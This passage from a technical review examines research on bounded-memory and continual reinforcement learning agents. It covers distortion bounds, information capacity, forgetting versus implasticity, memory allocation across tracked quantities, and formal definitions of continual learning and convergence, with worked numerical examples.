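Here h ranges over the histories that lead to s, and Q* is the optimal value for an agent that can use its whole history. The D in the bound is the largest D(τ) over all horizons τ of at least m. It differs from the "limiting distortion" that Abel, Barreto and colleagues use to define convergence.

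Suppose an agent sorts one parcel per step. A scanner shows whether each parcel is red or blue, and the two colours arrive in random order and equally often. The agent earns a reward of 1 for sending a red parcel left or a blue one right, and 0.9 otherwise. Its designer gives it a single situational state, "parcel waiting", which omits the colour. Sending a parcel left is worth 0.1 more after a red scan than after a blue one, and the choice does not affect later parcels, so the distortion is 0.1 for every horizon.

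An agent that remembered the colour would earn 1 per step. Any fixed policy without the colour earns 0.95, whether it goes left, goes right or picks at random. More data won't help, because the table's only entry for "left" averages over both colours. The bound allows a long-run loss of up to 0.4 per step. If a wrong choice earned 0 instead of 0.9, the distortion would be 1 and the bound would allow a loss of 4 per step, although no agent can lose more than 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee is therefore informative only when the distortion is below 1/4.

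Adding one bit of situational state to store the colour would remove the distortion. Distortion measures only the loss from dropping information that the agent received, so it would also be zero if the scanner didn't show the colour, in which case no policy could do better than guess.

Dong and colleagues give an example in which they calculate that the loss equals the distortion, which is 1. The agent has a single situational state and receives a reward of 1 whenever its action differs from its previous one. Alternating yields 1 per step, while always repeating the same action yields nothing, so they put the unavoidable loss at 1. But their definition also allows random policies. Choosing each action by coin flip changes the action half the time, so the best fixed policy loses only 1/2. A learner can also do better than the best fixed policy, as the tracking learner did on the ring, where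 it beat every fixed weight.

Large distortion does not always mean a large loss, either. In the service station, the histories just before and just after a slow job differ by about $54 in value, so the bound allows an unrealistic loss of more than $200 per step. Yet constant fast service is optimal and needs no memory. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) gives a simpler case, in which an agent does best by always moving right until it reaches the end of a corridor whose squares look alike but have very different values. Ordinary Q-learning fails even when the corridor is short. The paper's version of Q-learning sticks with one action until the observation changes, and it quickly learns to move right.

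This works because the agent gives the whole corridor the value of its entrance. Eberhard and colleagues prove that their method finds the best memoryless policy as long as that policy doesn't depend on which of the lookalike squares the agent enters first. This condition is weaker than requiring lookalike squares to have equal values. The proof covers only finite environments in which every episode ends. They also describe a case where the method can't work, because the right choice in one place requires the lookalike squares to have a positive value and the right choice in another requires a negative one.

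Even so, limiting the loss per step to four times the distortion is much better than some older methods achieve. Dong and colleagues describe a planning method that is given the rules of its environment and can still lose about the distortion multiplied by the averaging time of its final policy. With a distortion of 0.01 and an averaging time of 50, that is about 0.5 per step, compared with at most 0.04 for the learner. The planner weights all environment states equally when it fits its values, including states it will rarely visit. The learner updates entries only for situations it encounters, so common situations count for more.

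In Abel and Herrmann's summary of the theorem, the agent's shortfall depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity. The bound has no separate term for complexity, but their summary is reasonable in practice, because a small situational state is more likely to omit something important when the environment's future depends on more details of the past.

### Choosing what to learn

Dong and colleagues' agent always learns one number for each entry in its table. Lu and colleagues ask how a designer should decide what an agent learns. They treat the environment ℰ as a random draw from the designer's beliefs, so its entropy is the number of bits needed to identify it. If the agent will play one of 1,024 known arcade games, the entropy is at most 10 bits. For a robot that might work anywhere, it is impractically large, and for a coin whose bias could be any number between 0 and 1,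 it is infinite. An agent with limited memory therefore has to prioritize what it learns.

A *learning target*, written χ, is the information the agent sets out to acquire. To reach it, the agent needs 𝕀(χ; ℰ) bits, the mutual information between the target and the environment. This number can be small even when the environment's entropy is infinite.

In a row of 1,000 coins, each coin has an unknown probability of landing heads, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Learning every probability exactly would take infinitely many bits. Learning which coin is most likely to land heads takes about 10 bits. Learning which is the first coin in the row that lands heads at least 90% of the time takes 4.7 bits, because one coin in ten qualifies and the first is usually near the start. With a million coins, finding the one most likely to land heads would take 20 bits, while finding the first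 that qualifies would still take 4.7.

An agent that settles for the easier target gives up some reward. A coin that qualifies lands heads 95% of the time on average, compared with about 99.9% for the best of the thousand. An agent with only 100 tosses should accept this, since it can't try every coin once, but an agent with billions of tosses should look for something better. The idea resembles Simon's aspiration level, but it also measures how much less information an agent needs when it aims lower. The amount of information needed gives only a minimum for the time required, because a toss has two possible results and so provides at most one bit, and usually much less.

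Lu and colleagues distinguish the information an agent seeks from the information it retains. An *environment proxy*, a simplified stand-in for the environment, determines what information the epistemic state should retain. For the deep Q-network, the proxy is a function that gives the value of each action. The game's images contain an enormous amount of other information, most of which the network can discard.

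In both papers, a small agent can ignore most of its environment, but the results rely on different assumptions. Dong and colleagues' theorem holds in each environment separately, whatever the designer believed beforehand, while Lu and colleagues' bit counts depend on those beliefs. If only one coin in a thousand were good, the designer's figure of 4.7 bits would be wrong, and so would any plan based on it.

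### Limits of the guarantee

Dong and colleagues assume that a designer has already chosen the rule for updating the situational state and that the agent never changes it. This is a large assumption, because the distortion depends on that rule. The designer can't choose a rule by comparing distortions, since calculating them requires the optimal value of every action after every history, and a designer who knew those values wouldn't need a learning agent. The theorem also doesn't cover some practical agents, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, that learn their own update rule.

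An agent given extra memory to be on the safe side has to run much longer to get the same guarantee. Each extra bit doubles S, and the leading term of the per-step bound is proportional to √S / T^(1/5), so one extra bit multiplies the required running time by about 5.7, and ten extra bits multiply it by about 34 million.

The constants are also huge. With two situational states, two actions and no distortion, the leading term alone exceeds 1 per step until about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps have passed, which would take more than a billion years at one step per second. Until then, the bound is larger than any loss the agent could incur.

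Dong and colleagues call such bounds "very weak" and value them mainly for showing which quantities matter. When they ran the algorithm from the theorem on the service station, it took a very long time to improve. Their successful simulations used a version that the theorem does not cover. It lengthened the horizon smoothly, never reset its counts, and cut the coefficient of the optimism bonus from 4 to 0.44.

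The agent also needs unbounded memory, because its clock keeps running, its counts can grow without limit between resets, and its table holds exact real numbers. Abel and Herrmann call it a bounded agent, but its agent state can take infinitely many values, so it doesn't meet the strict definition. Rounding the numbers and capping the counts would be easy in practice, but the proof doesn't cover either change.

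The model also leaves out the agent's computation. The environment does not change until the agent finishes its calculations, and those calculations have no effect on it. Two programs that always choose the same actions count as the same agent, even if one takes a millisecond per step and the other takes a year.

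## How much an agent can remember and what it should forget

Dong and colleagues limit the size of an agent's table but don't consider its computing time. Kumar and colleagues limit computing time instead. Their running example is a program that predicts the next day's average electricity price. A common design trains a new neural network from scratch at the end of every month, using the last twelve months of data. Each new network gets no benefit from the computation used to train earlier ones, and the program can never learn anything that requires more than a year of data. It could retrain on its whole history after every new price if it had unlimited computing power, but with a fixed amount it has to choose what to keep.

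### Average reward on a fixed budget

Kumar and colleagues define the designer's problem as follows:

maximise lim inf E[(R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T)) / T] as T → ∞, subject to a limit on computation per step

If the running average never settles, the "lim inf" is the lowest level the average keeps returning to. They deliberately leave the limit on computation vague, because the bottleneck might be arithmetic, memory or communication between processors. In their analysis, they usually assume a single processor that can do a fixed number of arithmetic operations per step.

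When an agent is judged by average reward, forgetting matters only if it reduces later reward. Researchers in continual learning often use a different test, which scores an agent on every task it has ever seen, so any forgetting lowers its score. Under average reward, an assistant that answers questions about computer repairs loses nothing by forgetting a computer model that nobody owns any more. A software engineer who has forgotten a programming language can relearn it at the start of a year-long project and still do well. An agent also benefits from predicting what it will need to know, such as answers to questions about ice cream in summer.

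### From computation to memory

An agent acts only on its agent state U(t), so what it can know depends on how much information U(t) holds. Kumar and colleagues measure this by the entropy ℍ(U(t)), which is roughly the average number of bits needed to encode the state as efficiently as possible. An agent's *information capacity* is the upper limit on this entropy.

In most practical designs, limiting an agent's computation also limits its capacity. A neural network with N weights of K bits each can hold at most N × K bits. An ordinary training step adjusts every weight, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to N, and halving the computation available per step halves the size of the largest network the agent can train. Some designs avoid adjusting every weight by splitting the network into many "experts" and training only one per step. But each added expert still requires some computation,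 because another network has to score all the experts to choose one. Enlarging an external memory also adds computation if the agent has to search it.

The link between computation and memory depends on the agent's design, because an agent could store its entire history and consult only a few entries per step. Kumar and colleagues add that a machine limited to a fixed number of operations can compute only finitely many functions from observations to actions, but that limits what the agent can use in one step more than what it can store. A larger memory isn't always slower to search either, since looking up an exact key in a well-designed table takes about the same time however large the table is. The link is stronger when an agent has to find past experiences that only resemble the present one.

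A network usually holds far less information than its N × K bits would allow. As evidence, Kumar and colleagues cite distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a large one and typically does much better than if it had learned from the original data. The small network evidently had room for the better solution but could not find it on its own, which suggests that much of the large network's size just makes learning easier.

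### Splitting the error

To connect memory with performance, Kumar and colleagues consider an agent that predicts the next label Y(t+1) and scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. They compare three forecasts. P\* is the best forecast from the whole history, P̃ is the best forecast from the agent state, and P is the forecast the agent actually makes. The expected error then splits in two:

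E[d(P\* ‖ P)] = E[d(P\* ‖ P̃)] + E[d(P̃ ‖ P)]

prediction error = informational error + inferential error

To prove this, write the prediction error as the expected value of log P\*(Y) − log P(Y), then add and subtract log P̃(Y). This splits the error into informational error, which comes from information missing from the agent state, and inferential error, which comes from making poor use of the information that is there.

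The informational error also has a simple form. The expected value of −log P\*(Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the history is known, ℍ(Y(t+1) | H(t)). The expected value of −log P̃(Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent state is known, ℍ(Y(t+1) | U(t)). The agent computes its state from the history, so someone who knows the history learns nothing more about Y(t+1) from the state. The difference between the two uncertainties is therefore

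informational error = 𝕀(Y(t+1); H(t) | U(t))

which is the useful information in the history that the agent state lacks.

The mystery coin from the first section, which lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, shows both kinds of error. After many tosses, the full history identifies the coin almost with certainty. An agent that remembers only the latest toss should give an 82% probability to the next toss matching it. Its informational error is again 0.21 bits per toss, which only a better memory could remove. If the agent overconfidently gives a match 90%, it adds an inferential error of 0.04 bits, which better reasoning would remove.

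A memory of n bits can reduce the error by at most n bits. Kumar and colleagues prove that the gain over a forecaster with no data is 𝕀(Y(t+1); U(t)), which cannot exceed ℍ(U(t)). In the coin example, one bit of memory reduces the error from 0.53 bits to 0.21, a gain of 0.32 bits.

### Forgetting and implasticity

An agent can lack a useful piece of information because it once had it and dropped it, or because it never took it in. Kumar and colleagues call these *forgetting* and *implasticity*, and they prove that together they account for the whole informational error. The formula is simplest when the agent has run for a long time, its states and observations follow a stable statistical pattern, and the inputs it has to label are independent of the past:

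informational error = 𝕀(future; U(t−1) | U(t), O(t)) + 𝕀(future; O(t) | U(t))

Here "future" means all observations after time t. The forgetting term measures useful information from the previous state that is in neither the new state nor the new observation. The implasticity term measures useful information in the new observation that is missing from the new state.

Two one-bit agents can have the same error for opposite reasons. One always stores the latest toss of the mystery coin. It takes in each new result completely but discards the previous one, so its error of 0.21 bits is all due to forgetting. The other keeps only the first toss. It loses nothing it has stored but ignores every later result, so its error, also 0.21 bits, is all due to implasticity.

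Without the simplifying conditions, the theorem adds up the losses from every earlier step, and it counts information as lost only if later observations have not supplied it again. If an agent forgets today's temperature but can read it off a thermometer tomorrow, that doesn't count as a loss. Nor does forgetting something that will never matter again. This definition of forgetting is narrower than the usual meaning of "catastrophic forgetting", which includes losing skills that were useful only in the past.

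### Relearning in a world that never changes

The electricity example shows why a small agent may need to forget and relearn forever. Suppose there are only two seasons, each with its own fixed rule for predicting the next price from recent observations. An agent that is told the season and has enough memory for both rules learns them and eventually stops learning. A smaller agent has room for only one rule, so it learns the summer rule in summer, overwrites it with the winter rule in winter, and relearns the summer rule the next summer.

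Whether relearning is worthwhile depends on how long the seasons last. Suppose the right rule has an average error of 1 per day, and the agent has an error of 10 per day for the 20 days it takes to relearn a rule. Over a season of 180 days, its average error is (20 × 10 + 160 × 1) / 180 = 2. If a single compromise rule for both seasons has an error of 5 per day, relearning is much better. With seasons shorter than 45 days, the agent does better if it settles on the compromise and stops learning. As in the case for tracking, what the agent learns has to stay useful for long enough.

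A small agent can also perform permanently worse than a larger one. In another of Kumar and colleagues' examples, an agent predicts a sequence of bits in which each bit differs from the one before with a fixed but unknown probability p. An agent with plenty of memory learns p, and its regret per step relative to an agent that knew p from the start shrinks to zero. An agent with one bit of memory cannot store both the latest bit and an estimate of p, so its regret persists.

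In the simplest case, p is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the sequence either stays constant or alternates. An agent that stores the latest bit and always predicts a change is right every time if the sequence alternates and never if it is constant, so it averages 50%. Storing the latest bit is not always optimal for a one-bit agent, although Kumar and colleagues state that it is. An agent does better here if it predicts 1 at every step, except that it predicts 0 right after correctly predicting a 1. It needs only one bit, to remember which prediction comes next. It soon gets every bit right in an alternating sequence, half the bits in a sequence of 1s, and none in a sequence of 0s, so it averages 62.5%.

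Their conclusion about regret still holds, because no one-bit agent can always predict correctly. After correctly predicting a 1, the agent has the same state and observation whether the sequence is 1111… or 0101…, but the next bit is 1 in the first sequence and 0 in the second.

### Following a noisy signal

Kumar and colleagues work through one example in which they can calculate forgetting and implasticity exactly. A hidden level X drifts over time, and the agent sees noisy measurements Y of it:

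X(t+1) = ηX(t) + V(t+1)

Y(t+1) = X(t) + W(t+1)

V and W are random noise. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the level changes. The variance of V is 1 − η², which keeps the variance of the level at 1, and the measurement noise W has a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent stores a single number and updates it by the least mean squares rule:

U(t+1) = U(t) + α(Y(t+1) − U(t)) + Q(t+1)

As before, α is the step size. Q represents the rounding error from storing the number in limited memory. Kumar and colleagues treat Q as random noise and make it just large enough to limit U(t) to 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) of information about the history.

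If α is small, the agent changes its stored number slowly, so implasticity is high. As α increases, implasticity falls and forgetting rises, though both trends reverse slightly as α approaches 1. For η = 0.9, their formulas give an error of 0.29 bits at α = 0.1, almost all of it due to implasticity. At α = 1, where the agent keeps a rounded copy of the latest measurement, the error is 0.08 bits. The error is lowest at α = 0.59, where it is less than 0.02 bits and mostly due to forgetting. When the level changes more slowly, older measurements stay relevant for longer and the best α is smaller (0.47 for η = 0.95 and 0.25 for η = 0.99).

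The best step size does not depend on the agent's capacity. With this step size and no rounding, the stored number contains everything in the history that helps to predict the next measurement, so the best an agent with less memory can do is store a less precise copy of that number. This result holds only if the rounding noise adjusts to keep the capacity fixed. If the amount of noise is fixed instead, the best step size increases with the noise.

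A real agent would not know η, so it would have to learn its step size. Kumar and colleagues adapt an algorithm of Sutton's for this. In their simulation, the adapted version finds the best step size for a given capacity, while the original settles on a different one. They acknowledge that their calculation does not count the memory the agent needs to store its current step size and the two other numbers used to adjust it.

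This example shows how limited memory adds to an agent's error, but it is not evidence that limited memory causes endless learning. The hidden level keeps moving, so even an agent with unlimited memory would have to keep adjusting its estimate.

### Experiments on forgetting and exploration

Kumar and colleagues tested their ideas about forgetting on a modified version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Each task scrambled the pixels of all its images in the same random way and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might count as a 5. There were 100 scramblings with 400 images each, and the network received 16 images per step. One scrambling returned in every other task, while the rest appeared only once.

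In one comparison, each task lasted 2,000 steps, enough for the network to see each image about 80 times. One agent could store a million past examples for further practice, and another could store only 1,000. The agent with the smaller store quickly forgot the tasks that never returned, but its average accuracy was about the same as the other agent's. A second comparison tested an agent that erased its network and its stored examples after every task against one that erased nothing. Erasing hurt performance when tasks lasted 2,000 steps, but made little difference when they lasted 20,000, because relearning took up only a small part of each task.

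Erasing everything became an advantage when the network was very small. Kumar and colleagues reduced the width of its two hidden layers from 1,000 units to 100, 25 and 10, cutting it from about 1.8 million weights to about 8,000. As the network shrank, the agent that reset began to outperform the one that never reset. At a width of 10, the agent that never reset got worse over time.

This result fits the theory, but it has two weaknesses as evidence. The resets happened exactly when the task changed, but an agent outside the laboratory would have to work out for itself when to reset. The experiment also does not show whether the small network lacked room for new information or had become hard to train. The theory of forgetting and implasticity assumes that an agent makes perfect use of whatever it retains, which a network trained step by step does not.

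Kumar and colleagues also explain that an agent with unlimited computation could keep the original images and learn only how each new task had scrambled them. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, learning the scrambling takes about 6,400 bits for the pixels and 22 for the labels. The networks in the experiment learned each task almost from scratch because they had no practical way to use this shortcut.

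An agent that chooses its own actions also has to decide what is worth finding out. In one example, coin 1 lands heads 80% of the time, while coin 2 is either good and always lands heads, or bad and never does. At every step there is some chance that a new coin, equally likely to be good or bad, replaces coin 2. If this chance is 0.1%, the agent should try coin 2 again from time to time, even after it has landed tails. A failed trial loses 0.8 heads on average, but a good coin lasts about 1,000 steps and gives about 200 more heads than coin 1 would. If the chance is 99.9%, the agent should never try coin 2, because whatever it learns will almost certainly be out of date at the next step.

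Kumar and colleagues call information *durable* if it stays useful for a long time. They tested how much durability matters with two slot machines whose average payouts drifted at different speeds in different experiments. A standard method, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible payout for each machine from the agent's beliefs and plays the machine with the higher draw. A variant called predictive sampling explores less when information will soon be out of date. Over 200 steps, predictive sampling earned more, and its advantage was greatest when payouts changed fastest.

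However, an agent sometimes needs to explore more when its world changes faster. In another experiment, an agent using a form of Q-learning had to reach a goal in an environment with ten states and three actions, while the effects of the actions changed at random. The faster these effects changed, the more the agent benefited from exploring, because its old knowledge had become unreliable but new knowledge still lasted long enough to be worth acquiring. To the researchers' surprise, the best step size was 0.2 at both rates of change they tried.

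In the last experiment, an agent predicted one binary signal while observing 99 others, only nine of which were related to it. An agent that learned which signals were relevant eventually predicted as well as one that knew from the start, and better than one that ignored the extra signals. But handling all 100 signals took roughly 100 times as much computation, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Since their objective compares agents that use the same amount of computation, the experiment does not show that the extra learning would be worthwhile under that objective.

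### Dividing memory between two quantities

An agent that follows several things at once has to divide its memory between them. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2025) gives the best division for a standard prediction problem. Several hidden quantities change over time by a linear rule with Gaussian noise, and the agent receives noisy measurements of them. At every step it estimates them, trying to minimise the total squared error. Its state S(t) may hold at most B bits of information about the history H(t): 𝕀(S(t); H(t)) ≤ B.

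An agent with no memory limit can use the Kalman filter, known since 1960, to compute the best estimate of each quantity from the whole history. Even this estimate has some error, which no amount of memory can remove. Limited memory adds to the error because the agent can keep only an approximate copy of the best estimate.

Wen and colleagues start with an easier version of the problem, in which the agent may look back at its whole history at every step and only the estimate it produces has to fit within B bits. If a best estimate varies over time with variance λ, and the agent spends b bits on it, the smallest possible added error is

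λ × 2^(−2b)

so each extra bit cuts the added error to a quarter. (Their paper refers to bits, but its formulas use natural logarithms and therefore measure memory in nats. The figures here are in bits.)

Suppose the agent tracks electricity demand and wind speed, which are independent, and in suitable units their best estimates have variances of 4 and 1. With no memory, the added errors equal these variances. One bit of memory reduces the added error from 4 to 1 if used for demand, but only from 1 to 0.25 if used for wind. An agent with one bit should therefore use the whole bit for demand, which leaves an added error of 1 on each quantity.

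From then on, memory is equally valuable for both, and the agent should divide any further memory equally. With two bits in total, demand gets 1.5 and wind gets 0.5:

demand: 4 × 2^(−3) = 0.5

wind: 1 × 2^(−1) = 0.5

The total added error is 1. It would be 1.25 if the agent gave one bit to each quantity or both bits to demand. In general, the agent does best by ignoring any quantity whose best estimate has a variance below some threshold and reducing the added error of each of the others to that threshold, which is lower when the memory is larger.

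The half bit is possible because the limit applies to the average amount of information. The state can be any real number, as long as it is noisy enough. With one bit for demand, for example, the agent stores 0.75 times the best estimate plus random noise with a variance of 0.75. A physical memory with a single bit could record only whether the estimate was above or below average, and the smallest possible added error would then be 1.45 instead of 1.

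### Updating memory step by step

A real agent has to compute its new state from its old state and the latest measurement. This requirement can rule out even a short summary of the history, such as the result of the coin toss halfway through it. Wen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that updates its state step by step does as well as one that can look back at the full history.

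They prove this for any problem with a single hidden quantity and a single measurement per step, as long as B is greater than zero. The noise in the old state shrinks because the agent gives its old estimate less weight when it takes in a new measurement. The agent then adds fresh noise to bring the total up to the level its capacity requires. The result also holds in the long run for any number of hidden quantities that are stable and don't affect one another, if each has its own measurement. Demand and wind speed could be two such quantities.

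Deciding what to remember is harder when quantities affect one another. If today's wind affects tomorrow's demand, an agent with no memory to spare for wind speed lacks something it needs to update its estimate of demand. Wen and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to rule out such problems in the long run. The first is that the agent can update what it keeps without knowing what it has dropped, and the second is that the noise carried over from the old state does not exceed the noise allowed in the new one. These conditions are easy to check by computer for a particular system, but nobody knows whether they are necessary.

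In one of their computed examples, where some of the hidden quantities affect each other, the conditions fail when total memory is small, so the best way to divide memory is unknown. This gap matters because a theory of small agents should be most useful when memory is scarcest.

Another example has 300 independent quantities in three groups of 100. All have equally large random shocks, but the effects of a shock fade by 1%, 5% or 10% per step, depending on the group. The best estimates have variances of about 50, 10 and 5, so the slowest group should get all the memory until the total reaches about 118 bits, and the fastest group should get none until it reaches about 223. This resembles the advice to look for durable information, but it happens mostly because slow quantities accumulate more shocks and vary more, so ignoring them causes larger errors. If all three groups had a variance of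 1, a quantity in the slowest group would get only about 0.17 bits more than one in the fastest.

The agent in these examples also knows the rules of its world from the start, including how quickly each quantity changes and how noisy the measurements are, so it needs no memory to learn or store those rules. The results therefore show how to divide memory among changing facts, but not how much to use for learning how the world works. They also cover only prediction. Wen and colleagues leave to future work problems where the agent's actions affect its environment.

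### Can anyone measure information capacity?

A designer can count the weights in a network, but nobody can calculate the entropy of a large network's state, because it depends on the probability of every history the agent might have experienced. Lewandowski and colleagues object that explicit limits on agents are difficult to build into a problem and may reduce the benefit of making an agent larger.

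Before this objection appeared, Kumar and colleagues had argued that entropy closely approximates the storage an agent needs when the agent is large. They imagine describing an agent's state in English. If the text is long enough, the length of its shortest encoding is almost always close to the entropy. They suggest that far fewer than a trillion characters would be enough, while describing the state of a modern language model might take about five trillion. Wen and colleagues give a similar reason for limiting average information, and add that a hard limit on memory is difficult to handle mathematically.

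This is a reasonable defence of entropy as a measure of storage for very large agents, though not for an agent with one or two bits. It doesn't give designers a way to measure or enforce the limit. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues controlled the width of the network, the number of stored examples and the number of training steps, and never measured entropy. Entropy also counts useless randomness, such as the random weights a network starts with, so for the noisy signal Kumar and colleagues switched to 𝕀(U(t); H(t)), which counts only information about the history. Wen and colleagues use this measure throughout.

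### Does a slow start matter?

Average reward over an infinite future does not depend on the rewards in any finite period. An agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps and then behaves perfectly scores the same as one that behaves perfectly from the start.

One of Kumar and colleagues' two replies is that slow learning keeps reducing an agent's reward in a world where there is always more to learn. If new coins keep replacing old ones, for instance, an agent that takes longer to identify the better coin will always earn less on average. This answers the objection for agents that are always slow, but not for an agent that is slow only once.

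Their other reply deals with that case. Suppose an agent with a finite number of states makes the same bad choice for exactly 10,000 steps, whatever it observes, and then behaves well. To count the steps, it needs at least 10,000 different states, and it can never use them again, because returning to one would restart the bad behaviour. If more capacity always brings more reward, an agent of the same size that put those states to better use would earn more, so this agent cannot be the best of its size.

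This argument is valid for an agent with a fixed number of states, but the penalty is tiny. An agent with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 states. It could use half of them to count through a bad start of 2^99 steps, which at a billion steps per second would last far longer than the age of the universe. The other half would be as many states as an agent with 99 bits has, so the bad start would use up only one bit of capacity.

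The argument also fails if we measure capacity by entropy, as most of the monograph does. A counter always reads 5,000 at step 5,000, so its value is never uncertain and its entropy is always zero. The late starter could then count through its bad period without using any capacity. Kumar and colleagues accept that a second criterion for early performance may sometimes be useful, but suspect it will often be unnecessary. Their experiments in effect apply one, because they average reward over runs of limited length, where a slow start lowers the score.

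## Definitions of continual learning and of convergence

An agent that relearns the summer price rule every summer never stops learning, while an agent that picks the better coin and sticks to it stops learning once it has chosen. It is harder to say whether a language model with frozen weights has stopped, since its answers still change as its context grows, or whether a learner with a shrinking step size ever stops, since its changes get smaller but never quite end. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues propose a formal test. Informally, a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never stop learning.

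### Settling on a fixed behaviour

The test depends only on an agent's behaviour, meaning the probability it gives to each action after each history. To apply the test, a theorist first chooses a set of agents, the *agent basis*, whose members count as fixed behaviours. For the two coins, a natural basis contains "always toss coin 1" and "always toss coin 2". A *learning rule* σ selects one member after every history, and the agent then does what that member would do. One learning rule over this basis is "follow whichever member's coin has the better record".

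A basis *generates* an agent λ if some learning rule reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly:

λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history h that can occur

Here σ(h) is the member selected after h, and σ(h)(h) is what that member does after h. The basis for the two coins generates every agent that chooses its coin without randomising.

An agent *reaches* the basis if, after at least one possible history, it behaves like a single member of the basis forever, whatever it observes. For example, an agent that tosses each coin 50 times and then always tosses the one that gave more heads reaches the basis after 100 tosses. An agent is a *continual learning agent* if the basis generates it but it never reaches the basis.

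A continual learning problem consists of an environment, a measure of performance, a set of available agents, and a subset of those agents, called the basis, that generates the whole set. The problem is continual if none of the best-performing agents ever reaches the basis, meaning that none settles permanently on one of its members. Choosing between two coins that land heads with fixed probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 is not a continual problem, because "always toss coin 2" is a best agent and is in the basis. The problem changes if there is a 0.1% chance at each step that somebody secretly swaps the coins, and performance means average reward. An agent that settles on either coin then averages 0.65 per toss, and an agent that keeps checking can do better, so the problem is continual.

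The words "whatever it observes" make the test very strict. Suppose an agent always tosses the coin with the higher estimated chance of heads, adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to each coin's record as before. If nobody swaps the coins, this agent will almost certainly end up tossing one of them for ever. But the imaginary head keeps both estimates above zero, so a long enough run of tails could always make the agent change coins. It therefore never reaches the basis and counts as a continual learner. Abel and colleagues mention looser versions of the test, in which an agent has settled if it is very likely to keep to one member of the basis, or if it behaves nearly like one.

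No computer program can apply the strict test in every case. To prove this for "generates", Abel and colleagues describe an environment that displays the steps of a computation, and an agent that waits, and presses a button if the computation halts. A basis whose only member waits forever generates this agent only if the computation never halts, and no program can decide that for all computations. Whether an agent reaches a basis is also undecidable.

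### An environment with ten hidden problems

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a grid navigation problem. Ten MDPs share the grid's squares and actions but differ in their walls and rewards, and one is active at a time. The active MDP changes with probability 0.001 at each step, so each lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent sees which square it is on but not which MDP is active. Each member of the basis has a fixed default action for each square but takes a random action 15% of the time.

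Abel and colleagues compared two Q-learners. One kept its step size at 0.1, so that less than 10% of an old estimate was left after 22 updates. The other reduced its step size towards zero. The learner with the constant step size received more reward, averaged over 250 runs. They call the result unsurprising, and it illustrates the definition more than it tests it. A much larger agent could learn all ten problems once and then only need to work out which was active. Under the definition, that agent would still count as learning for ever, because its preferred actions would keep changing.

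The definition also covers learning to label a stream of images or other objects. If the basis contains all fixed classifiers, the problem is continual when the data change so much that every best agent has to keep switching between classifiers. If one fixed classifier is best throughout, the problem isn't continual, no matter how long the stream is.

*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a field in which agents keep learning, adapting and retaining knowledge across many tasks. Abel and colleagues' definition doesn't require an agent to retain anything, which fits Kumar and colleagues' view that forgetting matters only if it reduces later reward. Abel and colleagues also exclude any series of tasks that an agent can master once and for all.

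### Changing the basis changes the verdict

One objection to this definition is that the theorist chooses the basis. Abel and colleagues prove that a different choice can turn almost any continual learning problem into an ordinary one. Their proof adds all the best agents to the basis. The enlarged basis still generates every available agent, but the best agents now belong to it and so have nothing left to search for. When somebody keeps swapping the coins, for instance, the best way of checking and switching now counts as a fixed behaviour. The only exception is a problem in which every available agent is already either in the basis or among the best.

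Changing the basis can also make an agent that learns nothing count as a continual learner. Suppose the basis consists of two agents that alternate between the same two fixed coins. One tosses coin 1 on odd steps and coin 2 on even steps, and the other does the reverse. An agent that always tosses coin 2 has to switch between these two at every step, so it is a continual learner relative to this basis, although it ignores everything it sees. Abel and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that any agent can be described, in infinitely many ways, as endlessly switching between other agents.

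Whether a pair of coins poses a continual learning problem also depends on how the environment is described. If the description fixes the chances of heads at 0.5 and 0.8, the best agent can toss coin 2 without learning anything. A theorist may instead average over the designer's uncertainty about the two chances, as Kumar and colleagues do. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, any finite record of tosses leaves some chance that the neglected coin is better. An agent that stops checking that coin loses average reward, so all the best agents keep checking forever, though less and less often, and the problem is one of continual learning.

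Abel and colleagues reply that the definition is still useful. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning that relies on ideas like "learning" and "convergence" will need some arbitrary point of reference. They also argue that designers have much less freedom to choose this reference point in practice than the mathematics alone would allow, because limits on memory and computation restrict what they can build. A designer who chooses a neural network of a certain size has in effect chosen a basis, which is the set of possible settings of the network's weights. The learning rule is then gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

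This is a good answer to the odd and even agents, which no designer would choose, but it works less well when a system has more than one natural basis. For an example not taken from the paper, suppose a language model with frozen weights works as a programming assistant in a company, and its context holds what it has read there. One natural basis contains every possible setting of the weights. Each setting is a complete rule for turning a context into the next piece of text, and the frozen model is one of them, so it had already settled before it started work. Another natural basis contains simple habits, such as "indent with tabs" and "indent with spaces". If the assistant changes its habits whenever the company's instructions change, and new instructions can always arrive, it is a continual learner relative to this basis.

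Limits on computation don't help choose between these descriptions, because the same program runs on the same machine in both. Behdin and colleagues accept that learning from context can in principle count as a continual learning rule, with the context as part of the agent's changing state. They leave open whether a context of limited length lets an agent explore and work out which of its actions led to a reward.

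The choice of basis does not affect which agents perform best, because that depends only on the environment, the performance measure and the set of available agents. A company deciding whether to keep updating its assistant's weights therefore has to compare how well the updated and frozen versions perform. Knowing whether the frozen version counts as a learner helps little with that decision.

### When has a small agent converged?

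In an MDP, theorists usually say that an agent has converged when its behaviour or performance in each environment state stops changing. This definition is of little use if the environment state is hidden or too large to describe. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel and colleagues therefore define convergence in two ways for agents with finitely many states, both based on the agent state.

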